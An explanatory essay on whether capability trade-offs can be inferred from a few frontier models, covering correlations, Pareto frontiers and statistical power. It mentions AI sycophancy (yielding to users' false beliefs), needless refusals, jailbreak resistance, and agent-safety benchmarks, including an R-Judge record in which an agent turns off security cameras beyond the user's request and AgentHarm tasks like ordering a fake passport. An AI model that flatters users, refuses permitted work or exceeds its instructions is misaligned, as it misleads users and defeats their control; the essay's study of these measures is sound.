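# Inferring fundamental capability trade-offs from a few frontier models

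## What does it mean to say that two abilities trade off?

Two abilities of an AI model trade off when getting more of one means getting less of the other. Developers want a single model to write code, reason about science, refuse to help build a bomb, answer innocent questions about kitchen chemistry, and accept a user's corrections only when they are right. Researchers often test whether two of these aims conflict by scoring a few leading models on both. When the models that score higher on one score lower on the other, they conclude that the trade-off is inherent, meaning that nobody could build a model that does well on both.

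Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, give a recent example of the first part of this reasoning. They studied sycophancy, here the habit of going along with a user's false belief, in four models from OpenAI and Anthropic and two smaller ones that anyone can download. Anthropic's Opus 5 adopted the answer that a user suggested 21% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source that the prompt called trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so the model that better resisted users also rejected more good corrections. Shapira and colleagues interpret this pattern as a trade-off, but they expect better training to weaken it. *RMB* (2024), a test of the grading models that developers use in training, found that among about ten of these models, the ones ranking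 high on helpfulness tended to rank low on harmlessness. It gave as one reason an "intrinsic conflict" between the two aims.

### Models, training and scores

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses "frontier" for the world's most advanced AI systems. To make a frontier model, the developer first trains a network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but has no settled way of answering a question. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant.

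Post-training includes teaching the model to imitate good answers. It also includes preference training, in which people or other models compare pairs of answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first use the comparisons to train a separate reward model to predict which answer people would choose. The main model then learns by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty among the properties that developers instil after the first stage. A model's training recipe consists of its base model, data, objectives and methods.

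A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a panel is the set of models that a study compares. If model i scores xᵢ on one benchmark and yᵢ on another, and x̄ and ȳ are the panel's averages, the usual measure of how the two go together is Pearson's correlation:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Pearson's r runs from +1, when the points lie on a rising line, to −1, when they lie on a falling one. A rank correlation, most often Spearman's ρ, applies the same formula to the models' places in each ranking, so only their order counts and a single extreme score cannot dominate. The two can differ noticeably on the same data. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared 20 models' privacy scores on *POLAR-Bench*, a test of how well models guard a user's private information, with their results on a graduate-level science exam and got r = 0.75 and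 ρ = 0.85.

### From a slope to an impossibility

Written out, the inference has four lines:

1. Researchers score each model in a panel on ability A and ability B.
2. Within the panel, the models that score higher on A score lower on B.
3. So whatever makes a model better at A makes it worse at B.
4. So no possible model is good at both.

Line 1 assumes that a score reveals an ability. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, treats a model's score as a function of how much the tester spends on running it. Testers commonly report the score at which that function levels off, which works only if it does level off. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) reports that giving OpenAI's GPT-5.4 more computation when answering, with no retraining, raised its science score by 7.8 points relative to what its coding score would predict. A researcher who gave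 some models more computation than others could therefore create or erase a slope.

Line 2 describes the panel accurately if the scores are sound. Extending it to current models in general assumes that the panel's members are separate cases, and often they are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) checked all 210 pairs among 21 downloadable models for common descent and correctly identified every related pair. A separate test, designed for models that may differ in architecture, can trace which parts of Llama 3.2-3B came from Llama 3.1-8B, a larger model that the developer pruned to get a starting point for the smaller one. When two models related in this way share a quirk, they are closer to one observation than to two.

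The step to line 3 is larger, and easy to take without noticing. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested 121 models and found a correlation of −0.39 between resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and willingness to answer harmless requests. This correlation compares different models, which different companies built in different ways. It doesn't track changes in any one model or show what further training would do to it. Yet they describe the result as models getting worse at one ability as they improve at the other.

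Biologists have long distinguished three kinds of trade-off. *A review on trade-offs at the warm and cold ends* of species' ranges sets out the scheme of the evolutionary biologist Stephen Stearns. Two functions may compete for the same energy inside one organism, a genetic change within a population may help one trait and harm another, or two useful traits may be negatively associated across lineages. According to the review, the pattern across lineages can remain visible after the variation within populations has vanished or changed sign. A panel of released models is a comparison across lineages, but a developer wants to know what will happen inside the next model.

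The step most often fails because of a confounder, a common cause that makes two measures move together or in opposite directions without either affecting the other. For example, a bigger base model may improve both coding and reasoning. Shapira and colleagues name a possible confounder in their own comparison: a model that is more confident in its first answer will be less likely to change it in response to either a mistaken user or a reliable textbook. They therefore also varied the instructions given to one model at a time, which holds such differences fixed.

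Some writers skip the step by building it into their definition. Amin, for example, says that two capabilities "trade off" whenever their correlation across a panel is below zero, so line 3 just restates line 2. *Exploring psychological tradeoffs*, a methods paper for a field with the same problem, is more careful. It treats a negative correlation between two desirable traits as a reason to look for a trade-off, and calls for theory and further evidence before anyone asserts one.

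Line 4 then moves from the recipes people have used to all possible recipes. There is some direct evidence that the relation between two abilities depends on the recipe. *Safetywashing* (2024) computed rank correlations among capability benchmarks separately for base models and for chat models, which have had post-training. Most pairs of benchmarks were positively correlated in both groups, but the pattern of correlations differed noticeably between the groups.

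Defenders of line 4 sometimes also argue from the meanings of "helpful" and "harmless". A model asked how to make a bomb can be helpful or harmless but not both, an example the Google DeepMind paper uses when it describes a fundamental tension. The conflict is real for that request. But a score summarizes behaviour over many requests, and a model that can tell dangerous requests from innocent ones could refuse to explain the bomb and still help with everything innocent. So the example leaves open whether a model must give up help on innocent requests to be safe on dangerous ones, which is what most people mean by this trade-off.

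### Three claims of different strength

The single word "trade-off" therefore does duty for at least three claims, and they fall to different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the scores are negatively correlated in this panel. A scoring error, or a repeat of the measurements in which the slope disappeared, would refute it. Adding a new model would not, because although the larger panel's correlation may well differ, the old figure still correctly describes the old panel.

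A stronger claim is that, with current training recipes, a developer using a given method, data and budget can raise A only by lowering B. This is a recipe-bound trade-off, and the natural way to examine it is to train models. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models trained for helpfulness alone, for harmlessness alone, and for both. The model trained for both did not consistently come close to the specialists, which suggests that this kind of joint training does sacrifice some performance. However, the harmlessness-trained model beat the helpfulness-trained one on helpfulness tests built to catch answers that please but mislead, so the specialists were not pure opposites. To refute the claim for this recipe, someone would have to match both specialists with the same method, data and budget. Success with another method would show that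 the trade-off can be avoided, but it would not refute the claim about the original method. If the claim is instead about every recipe now in use, one current model that is good at both would refute it.

Strongest of all is the claim that no possible model has both, whatever its training: a fundamental trade-off. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, offers a definition that makes the difference exact. It concerns predictive models and the price of making them fair or interpretable, but it carries over. Let H be the set of models available to choose from. Let H_A be those whose loss on A is within some margin ε of the best, and H_C those that meet a requirement on B. A trade-off exists when the two have no member in common:

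H_A ∩ H_C = ∅

An empty overlap is a recipe-bound trade-off if H contains only the models that one recipe can produce, and a fundamental one if H contains every possible model. Fazelpour warns against assuming that the overlap is empty, because models that predict about equally well can differ a lot in other ways.

One model in the overlap is enough to prove that the overlap is not empty. But a panel is a tiny part of H, so the absence of such a model from the panel proves nothing about the rest of H. Establishing a fundamental trade-off requires an argument that covers every member of H. Researchers have described this kind of absence in opposite ways, though their plots can't show which description is right. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a safety benchmark, found no model that combined little harmful compliance with very few needless refusals, and described this as room for improvement. *Beyond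 Questions* (2026), which measures what models know, found none that combined high precision with high recall, and called the edge of its plot a "frontier boundary".

The privacy test by Zheng and colleagues illustrates the lopsidedness. Each model acts for a user whose documents it holds, and talks to another model that tries to extract protected details. Utility is the share of task-relevant facts that the model passes on, and privacy is the share of protected facts that it withholds. Llama-3.3-70B scored about 98 on privacy and 75 on utility, while Apertus-70B scored about 58 on privacy and 82 on utility. From these two models alone, higher privacy would appear to come with lower utility. But GLM-5.1 averaged 94.6 across the two measures, so it must have scored at least 89 on each. Because GLM-5.1 and three other models did well on both, Zheng and colleagues concluded that the trade-off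 is not fundamental.

They were entitled to that conclusion, with two qualifications. First, the line between Llama and Apertus remains, and several other models in the study, including Kimi-K2.5, combined near-perfect privacy with middling or low utility. Second, no model came near the maximum on both, so GLM-5.1 does not refute the narrower claim that gaining the last few points of privacy reduces utility somewhat. "Good at both" needs a number, because otherwise a defender of the trade-off can always raise the standard. In Fazelpour's definition, ε and the requirement on B supply that number.

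### Why panels are small, and what depends on them

Few organisations build frontier models. Amin collected every pair of published coding and science scores that met the study's criteria over nearly two years and ended up with 34 models from 10 developers, with a correlation of +0.72 between the two scores. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) finds that research on language relies on a handful of models. Studies can include more models when tests are cheap to run. Deniz and colleagues included 121, but they reached that number partly by using downloadable models, some with under a billion parameters.

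Testing agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, is expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one leaderboard spent about $40,000 to run 9 models on 9 benchmarks once each. It estimates that eight runs of each, the number needed for a statistically credible result, would cost about $320,000.

Providers also retire models. *When the Model Retires* (2026) records that Anthropic retired every Claude 3 model between October 2025 and April 2026, and that OpenAI scheduled GPT-4, o1 and several others for shutdown on a single day in October 2026. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested eight model variants, but the provider withdrew four of them a month after the measurements, so nobody can now run the study again as designed. A researcher who doubts an old slope may be unable to check it, let alone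 add models tested under the same conditions.

Belief in a trade-off can affect what researchers try to build. Rudin complained that many had given up trying to build interpretable models, whose workings a person can easily follow, because they believed in an older trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reproduced a chart from the US defence research agency DARPA that showed accuracy falling as interpretability rose, and pointed out that it was not based on data. In Rudin's own work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models let the team find errors in the data, and the most accurate predictors were simple. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes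 a similar case in credit scoring, where Bruce Hoadley of Fair Isaac made models more complex and saw no gain in performance.

Something similar may be happening with safety. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of a popular preference dataset, argues that presenting helpfulness and harmlessness as competing objectives encourages the belief that making a model safer must make it less useful. A developer who believes this will choose a balance between the two and stop looking for ways to improve both.

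It is also a mistake to overlook a real trade-off. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tested representative methods for making models yield less to unsupported pressure, and found that they often made the models worse at revising their answers in light of real evidence, even when the training targeted both abilities. A developer who assumed there was no trade-off would have measured only the drop in sycophancy and released a more stubborn model as an improvement.

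## What can a Pareto frontier of existing models show?

Researchers often support a trade-off claim with a scatter plot in which each model is a dot and each axis is an ability. A line called the Pareto frontier joins the dots along the upper right edge. The line slopes downward from left to right because of how researchers draw it, but it is easy to mistake for the limit of what anyone could build.

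### Dominance and the attainable set

Suppose that higher scores are better on both measures. Model i dominates model j if it does at least as well on both and better on at least one:

xᵢ ≥ xⱼ and yᵢ ≥ yⱼ, with at least one of the two strict

The Pareto frontier of a panel consists of the models that no other model in the panel dominates. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both abilities and better on at least one. Someone who cares only about these two abilities therefore has no reason to pick a dominated model. The choice between two models on the frontier depends on how much the person values each ability.

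The attainable set contains every pair of scores that some possible model could reach. If H is the set of all possible models, as in the strongest reading of Fazelpour's definition, then the attainable set is

S = {(x(h), y(h)) : h ∈ H}

A claim that a trade-off is fundamental is a claim about the Pareto frontier of S. If one possible model were best on both measures, that frontier would be a single point and there would be no trade-off.

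Every existing model is a possible model, so all the dots in a panel lie within S, and the panel's frontier lies on or inside the frontier of S. As with the overlap in Fazelpour's definition, a dot shows that its pair of scores is possible, but a blank area doesn't show that the scores there are impossible. Adding a model to the panel either moves its frontier outward or leaves it unchanged.

Existing models show that some combinations of scores besides their own are attainable, because an operator who sends each request at random to one of two models will get average scores on the straight line between them. However, models reach the frontier partly through luck on the test, so their scores tend to slightly overstate their ability.

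### Why every frontier slopes down

If two models on a frontier have different scores, one of them, i, has a higher x than the other, j. Then yᵢ must be lower than yⱼ, because otherwise i would dominate j, and j would not be on the frontier.

The same argument applies to every pair. The models on a frontier therefore rank in opposite orders on the two measures, and Spearman's ρ among them is −1 whenever there are at least two. This result doesn't depend on which models or abilities are compared. If ten models rank identically on two abilities, except that the top two swap places, ρ across all ten is 0.99, an almost perfect positive correlation. But only the top two are on the frontier, and ρ between them is −1.

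Abilities that have nothing to do with each other produce the same slope. In this invented panel of ten models, where 1 is the best rank, ρ is 0.006:

| Rank on ability A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on ability B | 4 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 6 |

If the models are ordered from best to worst on A, a model is on the frontier if it does better on B than every model before it. The frontier models here rank 1st, 3rd and 6th on A, and 4th, 2nd and 1st on B. A plot of only these three would look like a perfect trade-off.

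Three is also about the number to expect. List the models from best to worst on A. The k-th model is on the frontier exactly when it is the best on B among the first k. If the abilities are independent and there are no ties, each of those k models is equally likely to be the best, so the chance is 1/k. The expected number on the frontier is the sum of these chances:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.93

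Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, give the general formula and note that it holds for every continuous distribution, whether the scores bunch together or spread out. Database researchers call the frontier a "skyline", and *Sampling Based Approximate Skyline Calculation on Big Data* (2020) contains the same result. The frontier shrinks to one model only if the same model comes first on both abilities. With ten models and two unrelated abilities, this happens one time in ten, so the frontier slopes down the other nine times.

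With more measures, dominance becomes harder and frontiers become crowded. For n models and d independent measures, Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, give the expected number on the frontier, when n is large, as roughly

(ln n)^(d−1) / (d−1)!

For ten models, the exact formula is more useful. It gives about 5.1 frontier models with three measures, 6.9 with four and 8.1 with five, so a developer who announces that a model is on the Pareto frontier across five benchmarks may be saying very little.

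Keeping only the frontier is an extreme way of selecting models by their scores, and milder selection can also change the slope of a line fitted to those scores.

### A law from six classifiers

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) derived a numerical law from a Pareto frontier of image classifiers, networks that assign each photograph to one of 1,000 categories in the ImageNet collection. An attacker can often make such a network misread a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Su and colleagues asked whether years of rising accuracy had reduced robustness, meaning resistance to these attacks.

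They tested 18 networks from 2012 to 2017, in 7 families that differ in architecture, the layout of a network's layers: AlexNet, VGG, Inception, ResNet, DenseNet, MobileNet and NASNet. Accuracy ranged from 41.5% for the smallest MobileNet to 82.7% for NASNet. The four robustness metrics were:

- Attack success rate: how often an attack changes the network's answer as intended.
- Distortion: how large a change the attack needs, measured either over the whole image or as the largest change to any pixel. More distortion means a more robust network.
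- CLEVER score: an estimate, made without running an attack, of the smallest change that could work.
- Transferability: how often an image altered to fool one network also fools another, over all 306 ordered pairs.

The stronger attacks succeeded nearly every time on nearly every network, so success rates did little to separate them. The law concerns distortion:

distortion = a + b · log(classification error)

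When distortion is measured by the largest change to any pixel, the fitted line is distortion = 0.062 + 0.029 · ln(error). Halving the error therefore lowers the distortion by 0.029 × ln 2, or about 0.02, which Su and colleagues say is roughly 60% of AlexNet's distortion. They fitted a similar line to the CLEVER scores and concluded that "a better performance in testing accuracy in general reduces robustness".

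But they fitted the law to only six of the 18 networks, chosen because they were on the Pareto frontier: AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet. Among frontier models, distortion has to fall as accuracy rises, so b had to be positive regardless of how accuracy and robustness were related in the other twelve.

Six of the 18 networks are on the frontier. If accuracy and robustness were independent, one would expect about 3.5, and six or more would turn up about 8% of the time. This is a weak hint of a real negative relation in this panel, because the calculation treats the networks as separate cases and VGG-16 and VGG-19 are nearly the same design. The frontier did not have to be logarithmic, but a decent fit is not much of a test when the curve has two constants and the six points must already fall in order.

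The line also gives impossible values when extended. It reaches zero distortion at about 88% accuracy, which would mean an attacker could fool the network without changing the image, and it gives negative distortions beyond that. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) records an ordinary ImageNet classifier that reached 91.0% in 2022, so the true relation must bend before that point.

Within three families of models, accuracy and robustness tended to rise together as layers were added. The ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers had accuracies of 75.6%, 77.0% and 77.8%, and Su and colleagues found that the deeper ones were also slightly more robust, judged by the largest change to any pixel. They reported the same pattern for the DenseNets and the Inception networks. Along the frontier, however, which runs from AlexNet to NASNet across very different designs, robustness fell as accuracy rose. Su and colleagues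 concluded that architecture matters more to robustness than size does, and suggested that depth might help to improve the frontier.

Two years earlier, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, had found the opposite slope. Their eight networks included AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and three ResNets, and the more accurate ones generally took larger changes to fool. Rozsa and colleagues used quick attacks that push an image in a single direction, whereas Su and colleagues used multi-step attacks that search for a small change, so the later figures are probably closer to the smallest change that would fool each network. Still, the slope's sign changed with the attack method, so it is a poor basis for a general law.

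### What the panel left out

A developer who wants a robust classifier can use adversarial training, which means attacking the network during training and teaching it the correct labels for the altered images. The model list in Su and colleagues has 18 standard networks, none of them marked as adversarially trained.

The panel therefore shows, at most, what happened when developers pursued accuracy and paid no attention to attacks. In places, Su and colleagues write only that robustness suffers when designers pursue accuracy alone. But their conclusion that there is a "clear trade-off" between accuracy and robustness would also cover developers who tried for both, and the panel contained no such attempt. *On the uncertainty principle of neural networks*, a 2022 paper, went further and counted the 18-model result as evidence for a principle that limits neural networks in general.

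Adversarially trained networks existed at the time, but the early ones would not have changed the results much. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) trained Inception v3, one of the 18 architectures, on attacked images. This raised its accuracy under a simple one-step attack from 27.2% to 74.0%, but the network still had almost no resistance to multi-step attacks like those that Su and colleagues used. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) made Inception v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2 more resistant to attacks designed on other networks. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which came out a few months before the 18-model study, was the first to use multi-step adversarial training at ImageNet scale.

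Later networks went well beyond the old frontier. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four that had adversarial training. Here the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4 steps on a scale of 255:

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
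| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

On ordinary images Swin-L is more accurate than 15 of the 18 networks from 2018. Kurakin and colleagues found that a multi-step attack of the same size cut the accuracy of an ordinary Inception v3 from 78.3% to 5.5%. Su and colleagues measured the size of the change needed to fool a network, while Reznik and colleagues fixed the size and counted errors, so one can't place Swin-L exactly on the 2018 plot. But the difference between 62.3% and 5.5% is far too big for the choice of test to explain, so a network can be about as accurate as the best of 2017 and much less fragile.

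Accuracy and robustness rise together in this table, so the frontier is Swin-L alone. It would be just as wrong to infer that accuracy produces robustness, because ResNet-101 is less than a quarter the size of Swin-L and had a shorter training schedule, and Reznik and colleagues chose all four models for their strength under attack.

A narrower trade-off remains, in that adversarial training has usually made networks less accurate than ordinary training does. Bunzel compared 30 attack-resistant ImageNet classifiers with ordinary networks of the same or a closely similar architecture. The resistant networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate on ordinary images, with differences ranging from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. Bunzel took the ordinary networks' scores from the original training recipes rather than later, improved ones, which if anything makes the loss look smaller.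 The most accurate resistant network still reached about 81.5%, above 17 of the 18 networks from 2018 that once seemed to define the limit. It would take a mathematical proof to show whether some loss is unavoidable.

### Turning one weight in one model

Researchers also draw a different kind of frontier, by training the same model again and again while changing a single setting. The loss that Kurakin and colleagues used, the quantity that training reduces, has a setting of this kind. If a batch contains m images, of which k are attacked, and L is the loss on one image, then

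loss = [Σ L(ordinary images) + λ · Σ L(attacked images)] / [(m − k) + λk]

The weight λ sets how much the attacked images count in training. At λ = 0 they don't count at all, and as λ grows, training trades away more accuracy on ordinary images if that improves accuracy on attacked ones. Training one network at each of several values of λ and plotting its two accuracies traces a curve.

Such a curve supports a causal claim because the data, architecture and budget stay fixed. If accuracy on ordinary images falls as λ rises, and does so again when the researcher repeats the runs, then the change in λ caused the fall. The result is informative because both scores could have risen together. A researcher should therefore plot every run, since dropping the dominated ones would again guarantee a downward slope.

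A frontier over models from different developers supports no causal claim, because the developers hold none of these things fixed, but it is still useful to a buyer. If every more robust classifier available today is less accurate, the buyer has to give up some accuracy to get more robustness until a better model comes out.

A one-weight curve can't show what other recipes would achieve. Kurakin and colleagues made the simplest version of the comparison by training Inception v3 with and without attacked images. Including attacked images, with λ = 0.3, lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by 0.8 points, from 78.4% to 77.6%. They then added two blocks of layers and trained with attacked images again. Adversarial training still lowered the deeper network's ordinary accuracy, by 0.6 points, but that network beat the smaller one on both ordinary images (78.1% against 77.6%) and images altered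 by the one-step attack (75.7% against 74.0%).

Changing the training method can move the curve even when the architecture stays the same. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) modified the adversarial training of ViT-B, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models). This raised its accuracy on ordinary images from 62.3% to 69.1% and its accuracy under attack from 28.8% to 34.6%. On ResNet-50, *EasyRobust* (2025) beat one earlier method by 5.1 points on ordinary images and 6.3 under attack, and another by 9.5 and 8.7. A trade-off measured with either of the older methods would have been specific to that method.

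Even the direction of the slope can depend on the architecture. *RobustART* (2021) trained networks on equal numbers of ordinary and attacked images. This lowered accuracy on ordinary images in convolutional networks, the older type that includes ResNet and Inception, but raised it in transformers. In the test on the transformer ViT-B/16, the attacks were only an eighth as large as those in Reznik and colleagues' table, so the gain may not extend to training against stronger attacks.

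## How much can a handful of models tell us?

Researchers who keep every model in their panel, including dominated ones, may still find that the models better at one thing are worse at another. With few models, chance alone often produces such a correlation. A short calculation gives how often, and it can be applied to a 2026 audit of safety benchmarks, whose researchers saw a trade-off early and then tested more models.

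### A trade-off among seven models

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer could choose a model to use as an agent by its score on a single safety benchmark. They ran four such benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks, R-Judge and AgentHarm, at first seemed to rank models in opposite orders.

*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) contains 569 records of agents at work, each with a user's instruction, the agent's actions and the results. The model under test reads a record and judges whether the agent acted safely. In one record, a user who is leaving home asks the agent to turn off the electrical devices, and it turns off the security cameras too. Slightly more than half of the records are unsafe. Wang and colleagues mainly used specificity, the share of benign records that a model correctly calls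 benign, which is low for a model that calls nearly every record unsafe.

R-Judge tests a model as a judge, whereas AgentHarm tests what it does. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, wrote 110 openly malicious tasks, such as finding a passport forger on the dark web and ordering a fake passport by email. The model works with imitation tools and earns partial credit for each step it gets right. Wang and colleagues ran 44 of the tasks and turned the result round, so that higher is safer:

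safety = 1 − average share of the grading criteria that the model met

A model gets a high safety score if it refuses, but also if it tries to do harm and fails.

Across the first seven models, the rank correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety was −0.64. The models that were better at recognising innocent behaviour tended to complete more of the harmful tasks. One plausible explanation is that a more suspicious model refuses more malicious requests but also raises more false alarms about innocent behaviour. The correlation still rests on only seven models, even if this explanation makes it easier to believe.

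### How far from zero chance can go

A correlation is significant at the 5% level if two unrelated scores would produce one at least that far from zero, in either direction, no more than 5% of the time. For Pearson's r over n models, the smallest such value is

r = t / √(n − 2 + t²)

where t comes from a standard table (Student's t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom) and is 2.57 for seven models. The last two columns below give a panel's power, the chance that it yields a significant result when the true correlation has the size shown.

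| Models | Correlation needed for significance | Power if the true correlation is 0.5 | Power if it is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 12% | 7% |
| 7 | 0.75 | 20% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 31% | 13% |
| 18 | 0.47 | 57% | 22% |
| 29 | 0.37 | 80% | 35% |
| 85 | 0.21 | over 99% | 80% |

The correlation of −0.64 falls short of 0.75 in magnitude. If the two scores were unrelated, a sample of seven models would still give a rank correlation at least this far from zero about one time in seven.

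Ranks carry less information than scores, so using them makes very small panels even less informative. With five models, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal is significant. With four models, no result is significant, because a perfect match or reversal turns up by chance in 2 of the 24 possible orders, or 8% of the time. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) gives the general rule that with n models, the p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if the scores were unrelated) can't go below 2/n!. Later in their audit, Wang and colleagues compared models' general knowledge with their safety separately for each developer, and the correlation for Mistral's four models was exactly −1.00. Four models are too few for even a perfect correlation to establish a general trade-off.

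A confidence interval is more informative than a verdict of significant or not, because it gives the range of true correlations that fit the data. The usual method, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, first converts r to a scale on which the error is roughly normal and has about the same size whatever the true correlation:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), so the 95% interval is z ± 1.96/√(n − 3). The formula r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1) converts both ends back to correlations.

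For a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, z is −0.76 and the standard error is 1/√4 = 0.5. The interval for z runs from −1.74 to +0.22, and the interval for the correlation runs from −0.94 to +0.22. The results are therefore consistent with anything from an almost perfect trade-off to a weak tendency for the two scores to rise together. Researchers use the same conversion for rank correlations, as *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) does, although intervals for rank correlations should be slightly wider.

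The interval is narrow when there are many models and the correlation is strong. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) found a correlation of 0.88 between two tests of spatial understanding across 49 models, with an interval from 0.78 to 0.93, in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* include any pair of benchmarks with at least five models in common, and the median correlation is 0.73. For a pair with only five models, the interval around 0.73 would run from −0.43 to +0.98. Epoch AI warns that its estimates rest on few observations.

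Real benchmarks behave much as the formula predicts. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) drew random subsets of models and recalculated how well pairs of benchmarks agreed. With the smallest subsets, the standard deviation of the result approached 0.25. They recommend using at least ten models, preferably more, to check whether two benchmarks agree, where correlations are usually high. Ten models are too few for most trade-off claims, because the interval around a correlation of −0.5 would run from −0.86 to +0.19.

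### How many models are enough

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation, a researcher needs about

n = 3 + [(1.96 + 0.84) / z]²

models, where z is the Fisher value of the true correlation. This gives 29 models for a correlation of 0.5 and 85 for one of 0.3, whether positive or negative. A rank test needs somewhat more. *STAMP* (2026), which predicts how image models will do on unfamiliar data, simulated the Spearman test with 27 models and a true correlation of 0.5. The power was about 68%, where the formula gives 77%.

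Low statistical power is a reason to distrust significant results as well as null ones. A correlation over seven models has to reach 0.75 in magnitude to count as significant. If the true correlation is −0.3, every significant result in the right direction is at least two and a half times the true value. If researchers publish only the significant results from small sets of models, the published trade-offs will be much stronger than the real ones.

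Asking each model more questions does not make up for having few models. *Is Capability a Liability?* put about 330 forecasting questions to 28 models, giving about 9,240 model-question pairs, but the sample size for a correlation across models is still 28. The paper also reports bootstrap intervals, calculated by drawing thousands of new panels of models at random from the existing one, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the correlation each time. These intervals show how much the result depends on which models happened to be in the panel, but the bootstrap adds no data on models outside it.

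### From seven models to eighteen

Once Wang and colleagues had scores on both benchmarks for 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. They then drew random sets of seven from the 18. A quarter of these sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about the same share as unrelated scores would give. Anyone who had started with a different seven could easily have reported another trade-off, or a synergy.

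The seven models with the highest reported results on GPQA, a graduate-level science exam, are o3-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and four from OpenAI's GPT series. Among them, the published scores for R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety have a correlation of +0.68. A researcher who tested only these models would have concluded that there is a synergy between the two kinds of safety.

Even with 18 models, the estimate depends heavily on whether a single developer's models are included. Removing Meta's three Llama models raises it to +0.39, and removing OpenAI's six lowers it to −0.22. Llama-3.1-8B has a lot of influence because it has the best AgentHarm safety score of the 18 (0.89) and the worst R-Judge specificity (0.04).

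In a smaller panel, one model can change the sign of a correlation. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models whether hotel reviews were genuine, then told them they were wrong. Models that called more reviews genuine at the start were slightly less likely to abandon a correct answer, with a correlation of −0.16. Jittham attributed the pattern mainly to GPT-4.1, which called 92.5% of the reviews genuine. Among the other five models, the correlation is +0.54. Neither correlation is strong evidence with so few models, and Jittham did not treat the original one as reliable.

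The larger panel in the audit leaves open whether R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety are related. The correlation across its 18 models is +0.02, with a 95% Fisher interval from −0.45 to +0.48. That rules out a trade-off as strong as the −0.64 first seen, but a correlation of −0.4 remains possible, as does an equally strong positive one. The interval should probably be wider, because the formula assumes that the models are independent and several come from the same developer. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by resampling whole model families instead of individual models.

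So the eleven extra models removed the evidence for a trade-off but provided little evidence against a moderate one. The power calculation supports the same conclusion, since Wang and colleagues estimate that 0.62 is the smallest correlation they could detect with 80% power using 18 models.

Their firmer finding is that the benchmarks can't replace one another. Among the 18 models, one that scores near the top on one benchmark can be near the bottom on another. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, had already run 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found no sign that the rankings agreed. But a lack of agreement doesn't establish a trade-off, which would require models that rank high on one benchmark to tend to rank low on another.

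### Two more correlations that shrank

Two other correlations in the audit also changed as the panel grew. The first, between R-Judge specificity and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 0.85 across the first nine models to 0.16 across 20. Leaving out one developer's models at a time from the panel of 20 gave correlations between 0.04 and 0.32.

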